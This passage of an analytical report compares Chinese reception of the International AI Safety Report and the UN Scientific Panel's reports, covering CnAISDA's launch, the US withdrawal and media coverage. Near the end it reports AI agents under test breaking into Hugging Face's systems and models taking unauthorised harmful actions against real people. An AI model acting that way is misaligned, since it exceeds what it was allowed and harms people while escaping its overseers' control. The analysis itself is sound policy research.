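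Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly over open-source AI. Fu argued that openness makes it easier to find and fix problems, and that secrecy at the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio worried that criminals would misuse open models, though he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. The January edition has a section on how open-weight models affect risk, but neither the BBC nor CISS records Fu challenging it.

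Fu spent more time on relations with the United States. According to Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, she said the two countries could control "the machine" if they worked together, but that many people were not optimistic. She did not suggest the Report as a starting point for cooperation, although both governments still had nominees on its Expert Advisory Panel then.

### The launch of CnAISDA

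The next day, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at another side event. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- **Universities and academies:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
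- **Institutes under the industry ministry:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

Xue Lan, who chaired the event, described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with such institutes abroad. Fu had explained on her panel that China chose a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing organisations. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published the fullest account of the day, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

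CnAISDA is a reasonable counterpart to the British institute as a point of contact for foreigners, but the two are much less alike in other respects. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, while CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Several members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

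Its government mandate is also unclear. Fu and I-AIIG both claimed government support. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but could not establish which part of the government provided the support, though they suggest the National Development and Reform Commission as one possibility. Concordia AI noted that government representatives had not yet publicly endorsed the association. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory at the industry ministry, did speak at the launch, but mainly about uses of AI in farming, business and healthcare.

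None of the founders is known to have cited the Report at the launch. According to I-AIIG, Andrew Yao told the audience that the international scientific community had reached a consensus. He was one of the Report's senior advisers and could easily have mentioned it there. Concordia AI's account of the summit and the launch does not mention the Report either, even though one of its staff helped write it.

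The association's launch document is more revealing because the founders had time to choose their words. In the excerpt that Singer and colleagues reproduce, the founders welcome intergovernmental summits and "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", without naming any. They want the UN to be the central platform for consultations, and safety institutes to discuss common risks and share good practice. They also propose a scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment".

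The Report already did part of this work, and the founders must have known that, since Zeng Yi and Yao both belong to founding institutions. They may have left the Report out because they felt that everyone in the room knew it, or that naming it would weaken the case for new panels. Xue introduced the association as a way of carrying out China's 2023 Initiative, as TC260 had done with its safety framework. The founders did not present the association as a partner for the Report.

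CnAISDA got far more attention in China than the Report did. Concordia AI describes extensive state media coverage, and I-AIIG counted more than 140,000 people watching online.

### The American withdrawal from the 2026 edition

The contributors' page of the first full edition, published in January 2025, lists 30 countries that nominated advisers. The page in the second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues (2026), lists the same countries except the United States, whose nominee for the first had been Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. China is on both lists.

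Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version. The US government has not given a reason, and the Department of Commerce did not reply when a journalist asked for one. The government may have objected to the contents, or it may have been pulling back from international commitments in general, as it did when it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

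No Chinese official or news outlet is known to have commented on the American withdrawal. Xu did not mention it in a China Daily article about the 2026 edition.

That silence is surprising. A year earlier, Gong and Cao had both contrasted America's refusal to sign the Paris statement with China's willingness to cooperate. By February 2026 the contrast flattered China even more, because China had stayed in a scientific project that the United States had left. If Beijing saw the Report as an important forum, its media would probably have pointed this out, but Beijing would have had little reason to keep its nominee there if it saw the Report as a hostile Western product. The most likely explanation is that few Chinese officials or people in the state media were paying much attention to who backed the Report.

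### Delhi, February 2026

The British minister who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition expected it to be "showcased" at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Vice Minister of Science and Technology Chen Jiachang spoke there for China on 19 February. I-AIIG (2026), whose account comes from the science ministry, reports that Chen presented Xi's 2023 Initiative and China's achievements in AI. He acknowledged that AI brings risks that countries must handle together, and promised to help carry out the UN resolution on building AI capacity and to support developing countries. The account does not mention the Report.

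Chen held the same rank in the same ministry as Wu Zhaohui had at Bletchley, so China's more senior representation in Paris did not last. Relations with the host may again explain part of this. NDTV reported that India's consul general in Shanghai welcomed China's decision to attend as a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, which suggests that Chinese attendance had not been certain. The summit also fell in the week of Lunar New Year, when more senior leaders may have preferred to stay at home.

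Chinese experts took part in the summit's less visible work. Liang Zheng, whose China Daily column appeared shortly before the summit, sat on the working group for resilience, innovation and efficiency and made recommendations on the summit's final documents. Wang Jingyu, also of I-AIIG, attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. The Report would have been an obvious topic there, but I-AIIG does not describe the discussion.

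China, Britain and the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, along with 87 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), mentions neither the Report nor the UN Scientific Panel. Its passage on security says only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognises voluntary measures by industry. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told AFP that American support for the declaration showed its agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). A Chinese vice minister's failure to mention the Report is hardly a snub, since India left it out of its own summit's declaration even though its technology minister had written a foreword to the Report.

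### Was Paris the cause?

CnAISDA is the best candidate for a lasting change, but its founders had been working towards it since well before the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to Bletchley and to the British and American institutes announced there. Chinese participants discussed a national institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and that September Zeng showed a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". All this happened before the first full edition of the Report existed. Paris gave the founders an audience and a date. (Singer later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, so he is not a complete outsider to this story.)

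Official concern about AI risk also grew in the weeks after Paris. On 25 February the government published a revised national emergency plan that included AI among the risks to monitor, and three days later Xi presented AI safety to the Politburo as part of national security. Concordia AI links both to a Communist Party decision of July 2024 that called for a system to supervise AI safety. That decision and Ding's speech in Davos both came before the summit, so it is hard to credit the summit with the growing concern.

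DeepSeek's success explains some of the confidence shown in Paris. Gong wrote that the company was "on everyone's lips", and its open model gave Fu a strong example for her argument with Bengio. Its success also worked against the Report's emphasis on safety. Singer and colleagues find that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth. People celebrating DeepSeek could have cited the Report, since Bengio's note at the front uses R1 as evidence that researchers were making advanced AI cheaper. No Chinese commentator is known to have done so. Gong instead quoted an American newspaper's interview with a French executive.

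The new American administration probably had more effect on how China presented itself. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and criticised European regulation. His attack on Europe shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that the United States and the EU were aligned on AI safety, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Because the United States did not sign the summit's agreement, China could look cooperative simply by signing it. If this explanation is right, Chinese praise for the Report should have increased after the United States dropped out of it, but there is no sign that it did.

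The UN's plans best explain what stayed the same. Governments had already agreed on a UN scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so by the time of the Paris summit China could support international science on AI without supporting a report with a British secretariat. Brookings reports that in July 2026 the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, while China was building up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. China had already called for universal participation when it attended the Bletchley summit, before the Report, DeepSeek's breakthrough or Trump's return to office. The Report had only 29 nominating countries and could not provide that, and the Paris summit did not change this.

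## How does the UN panel's report fare by comparison?

Chinese media covered the UN Scientific Panel's first report much faster and more widely than the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua ran stories in English and Chinese within a day, and at least five other Chinese outlets carried the news on the same date. Chinese officials have welcomed the panel itself, but none is known to have commented on its findings.

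The two documents are similar enough for a useful comparison. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel, both documents warn of catastrophic harm, and neither recommends policies. The most obvious difference is the panel's UN mandate, but several other differences could also have affected the coverage.

### The panel and its Chinese members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, according to the panel's *Panel Members* list. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence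 Institute. Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, is not a member.

Wang and Song helped write the UN report, whereas Zeng can only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. But Wang and Song sit on the UN panel as individuals, so their authorship does not commit the Chinese government to the findings either.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report's page lists seven areas of study, including health, the economy, security and child safety. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Like the International AI Safety Report, it describes the dilemma about acting before the evidence is clear. The UN offers an executive summary in Chinese, but the full text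 is available only in English and French.

### The first day of coverage

Cailian Press's *联合国专家组警告* (2026), from a financial news service, is the earliest known Chinese story, published at half past midnight on 2 July, Beijing time. It opened with the panel's warning that nobody could guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, then quoted Bengio on deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Xinhua published its English story a little over an hour later and its Chinese story at one in the afternoon.

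Other outlets reprinted, shortened or rewrote the news:

- **Qianlong:** this Beijing news site reprinted Xinhua's Chinese story 45 minutes after it appeared.
- **TMTPost:** the technology outlet cut the same story to two sentences.
- **IT Home:** the technology site wrote its own item from the UN's website. It included the panel's estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 strongest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.
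- **A local newspaper:** its video item had the hashtag "UN warns AI may bring catastrophic risk" and mentioned loss of control and biological threats.

Chinese editors were evidently free to publish such warnings, even in headlines. The Report contains much of the same material, so its subject matter cannot explain why they paid it so little attention.

Xinhua's Chinese story was more measured, beginning with AI's benefits for health, education and development before warning of possible catastrophic consequences. Xinhua also wrote, and put in the headline, that the panel's report called on countries to improve AI governance quickly, although Mila notes that the panel deliberately avoided policy recommendations to keep its work from becoming politicised. In February, China Daily had similarly presented international coordination as a theme of the Report.

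Xinhua's Chinese and English stories both described the UN report as giving member states a "shared evidence base" (共享的证据基础). Neither put the phrase in quotation marks, so it reads as Xinhua's own judgement, but the reporters may have been repeating the panel's description of its own work. The Chinese sentence ends a paragraph that begins "the report points out", and the English story draws heavily on the panel's press release.

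Cailian Press also wrote that the UN document was known as the first independent global assessment of AI's risks and opportunities, and the local newspaper repeated this as fact. By then the Report had appeared in three full-length editions, counting the interim one. The claim probably came from the UN, which calls the panel's work "first-of-its-kind", so it is weak evidence that Chinese editors were deliberately ignoring the Report.

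### How Fudan and Tsinghua scholars used it

On 6 July, Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) published a long commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praising the panel for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" in a short time. CGAIG thinks the report's main contribution is to move AI governance "from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence". It also likes the report's balance between benefits and risks, and its attention to whether developing countries can influence AI as well as use it.

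Much of this praise could apply to the Report, which also brings together experts from many countries to summarise scattered research. CGAIG's commentary lists the places where discussion of AI had been scattered, from company safety reports to academic papers, but does not mention the Report, which the centre had covered in February. The centre had not turned against the Report, since its survey eleven days later called the January 2025 edition a landmark. More likely, the writers wanted to explain why the UN's work was new, and mentioning an earlier assessment with the same chair would have made that harder.

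Two of the qualities that CGAIG praises are harder to find in the Report. The UN panel presents its work to a dialogue open to all 193 member states, and the panel's document discusses developing countries' needs throughout. The Report has no such forum, and its 2026 edition dropped the chapter on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries.

The Fudan scholars also looked at who paid for the panel, naming the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. They observe that rich countries and a few foundations still fund many bodies meant to serve the Global South. They accept this as a realistic form of cooperation, provided that the money brings shared ownership and not just the donors' agenda. By that standard, a British secretariat would not disqualify the Report, but the scholars might ask how much control it gave Britain.

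Xiao Qian of Tsinghua took a different lesson from the UN report. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, highlights the finding that the "AI divide" increasingly concerns who can shape the technology's future, and does not mention catastrophic risk. Xiao had used the Report's three categories of risk in an article for *Foreign Policy*, so the choice probably reflects each article's subject and audience. The CGTN commentary was for a foreign audience and appeared in the week of a conference promoting China's ideas on governance, so the UN's evidence on inequality was more useful.

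### Officials praised the panel and ignored its findings

The Chinese government supported the panel before it had produced anything. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the resolution creating the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant step forward in global AI governance". No Chinese official is known to have said anything comparable about the Report.

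After the panel published its findings, Chinese officials had two good opportunities to use them. The first was the Global Dialogue, where the panel's report was supposed to be a common scientific starting point. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke there on 6 July about bridging AI divides, a subject on which the panel had plenty to offer. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he emphasised the UN's role, help for developing countries, and each country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. The ministry's summary does not mention the panel's report, though the summary is only three short paragraphs long.

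The second opportunity is better evidence because the full speech is available. On 21 August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, addressed a meeting in Xi'an attended by the UN's deputy secretary-general. In the speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun credited the UN with providing "important platforms" by holding the dialogue and establishing the panel. Sun cited none of the panel's findings, even in the section on risk. That section mentions AI models that "are said to" be able to attack critical infrastructure, but doesn't identify who said so. China's Framework 3.0, a few weeks later, was similarly vague about its sources.

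The Foreign Ministry has named the UN panel and, as far as is known, not the International AI Safety Report. This is reasonable evidence that it prefers the panel as an institution. But its officials have not cited the findings of either, so a UN mandate has not been enough to change how they use evidence.

### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The brief examines how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this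 incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable systems.

The Chinese technology site DoNews published an item that evening. According to a notice at the bottom, an AI model generated the text, so the item shows how quickly the news reached Chinese readers but not what any editor thought of it.

A week later, the city broadcaster in Qingzhou, Shandong province, posted a more substantial television report. The report retells the incident at length. It introduces Bengio as the panel's co-chair and a Turing Award winner, and quotes his warning to the UN Security Council that visibility ahead is getting worse as AI speeds up. Scholars from Fudan, Tsinghua and Renmin University comment on the risks.

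The Renmin scholar is Zeng Yi, whom the programme identifies only as a professor there. Zeng says the agents did not intend to harm anyone but had learned unacceptable ways of solving problems. In his view, companies cannot be relied on to regulate themselves, and neutral third parties should test their systems. Zeng was promoting the work of a panel he does not belong to, on a subject the Report also covers.

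The programme then turns to China's Framework 3.0 and its measures for AI agents, such as human approval for important decisions and a unique identity for each agent. It uses the UN brief to explain the problem and the Chinese framework to offer an answer. The framework came out a week before the brief, so it could not have been a response to the brief.

### The two reports on the same measures

| Measure | The Report, February 2026 edition | UN panel's report, July 2026 |
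|---|---|---|
| First known state media story | After 11 days | Within a day |
| Languages of state media stories | English | English and Chinese |
| Known news outlets | China Daily | Xinhua, Qianlong, TMTPost, Cailian Press, IT Home, a local newspaper |
| Fudan commentary | After 21 days | After 5 days |
| State media's description | "Comprehensive global assessment" | "Independent scientific assessment" |
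| Official reaction | None known | Praise for the panel, nothing on its findings |

The coverage of the two reports differed greatly in speed, language and number of outlets, but much less in wording. Xu's China Daily article also used the phrase "shared evidence base" for the Report, once in a quotation from its lead writer Stephen Clare and once in a description of the contributors' aims. Xinhua's phrasing was more direct, but readers of either article would have learned that an international group of experts was trying to give governments common facts.

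Xinhua could easily have written a similar story about the Report. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the February edition, called the Report "internationally shared" and "science-based", and mentioned nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its first two paragraphs contained the wording a reporter would have needed to present the Report as a global scientific project.

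The Chinese coverage of the UN report also makes the lack of coverage of the Report slightly more informative. Searches found Chinese-language items about the panel on several ordinary news sites, even though Chinese outlets translated its name in different ways. Outside searches can therefore find this kind of article, so a similar wave of coverage of the Report in February would probably have left some trace. The searches could still have missed a single short item that no other site reprinted.

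### Other explanations for the gap

Since the two reports share a chair and a central argument, the UN's involvement probably explains much of the gap. This may simply be because Xinhua's correspondents routinely cover events at the United Nations. Xinhua filed its first two stories from there, and the secretary-general helped launch the UN report. The February edition had no comparable event that Xinhua would routinely cover.

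That routine is partly political, because a state news agency is covering an institution that its government regards as the main channel for global governance. But an editor who runs a UN story out of habit has not judged the quality of the science, and it is impossible to tell from the stories alone whether they reflect habit or approval.

The UN report was also better timed. Brookings describes a period of about six weeks that included a G7 summit, the Geneva dialogue and preparations for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so Chinese editors and scholars were already thinking about AI governance. The Report's February edition came out two weeks before Lunar New Year. Fudan's commentary on it appeared a week after the holiday began, and the holiday may explain much of the centre's slower response.

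Public interest in AI risk had probably grown between February and July. By then, people were worried about what the newest models could do. In May, for example, the American columnist Thomas Friedman had called for China and the United States to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The best-known incidents came too late to explain the coverage on 2 July, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins from late July onwards. Those disclosures help to explain why a Chinese broadcaster gave so much time to the September brief, which was about one of them.

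The UN report's broader scope gave Chinese writers more to use. Xinhua could begin with development, Fudan could praise the attention to the Global South, and Xiao could write about unequal influence over AI. The February edition of the Report was narrower and offered less on all these subjects. The UN report was also the panel's first, while the February edition followed an earlier one. The January 2025 edition would be a fairer comparison for novelty, but it came out on Chinese New Year's Day.

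### British findings in the Chinese press

Chinese state media do not avoid Western assessments of AI simply because they are Western, since they have covered the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, where the Report has its secretariat. The institute reported in August 2026 that some American AI models had taken unauthorised and potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests. Xinhua covered this the next day in a Chinese-language story from London that named the institute in its first sentence.

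Cao Yuanlong then relied on the same findings in a Guangming Daily article on 14 August about AI systems that exceed their limits. Many of the other authorities he draws on are also Western, including Henry Kissinger, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and a co-founder of Anthropic. Cao does not name the Report, and he does not cite the UN panel's report, which covered the same risks and had come out only six weeks earlier. He mentions the UN's Global Dialogue near the end as a sign of growing consensus, alongside China's own conference and new cooperation organisation.

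The British findings were attractive because, unlike the Report, they were new, involved specific incidents, and concerned the products of American companies, as Xinhua's headline made clear. Cao could also add that Hugging Face had used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu to help stop the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The Report summarises research that others have already published, so it seldom gives a news editor anything as concrete.

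However, Chinese media covered the UN report even though it was a synthesis, and the institute's test results even though they were British. The Report was both a synthesis and British-run, and it got one known article. Editors may have passed over it because of that combination, since it had neither new incidents nor a UN launch to draw their attention. With only one or two cases of each kind, chance and timing could also explain the pattern.
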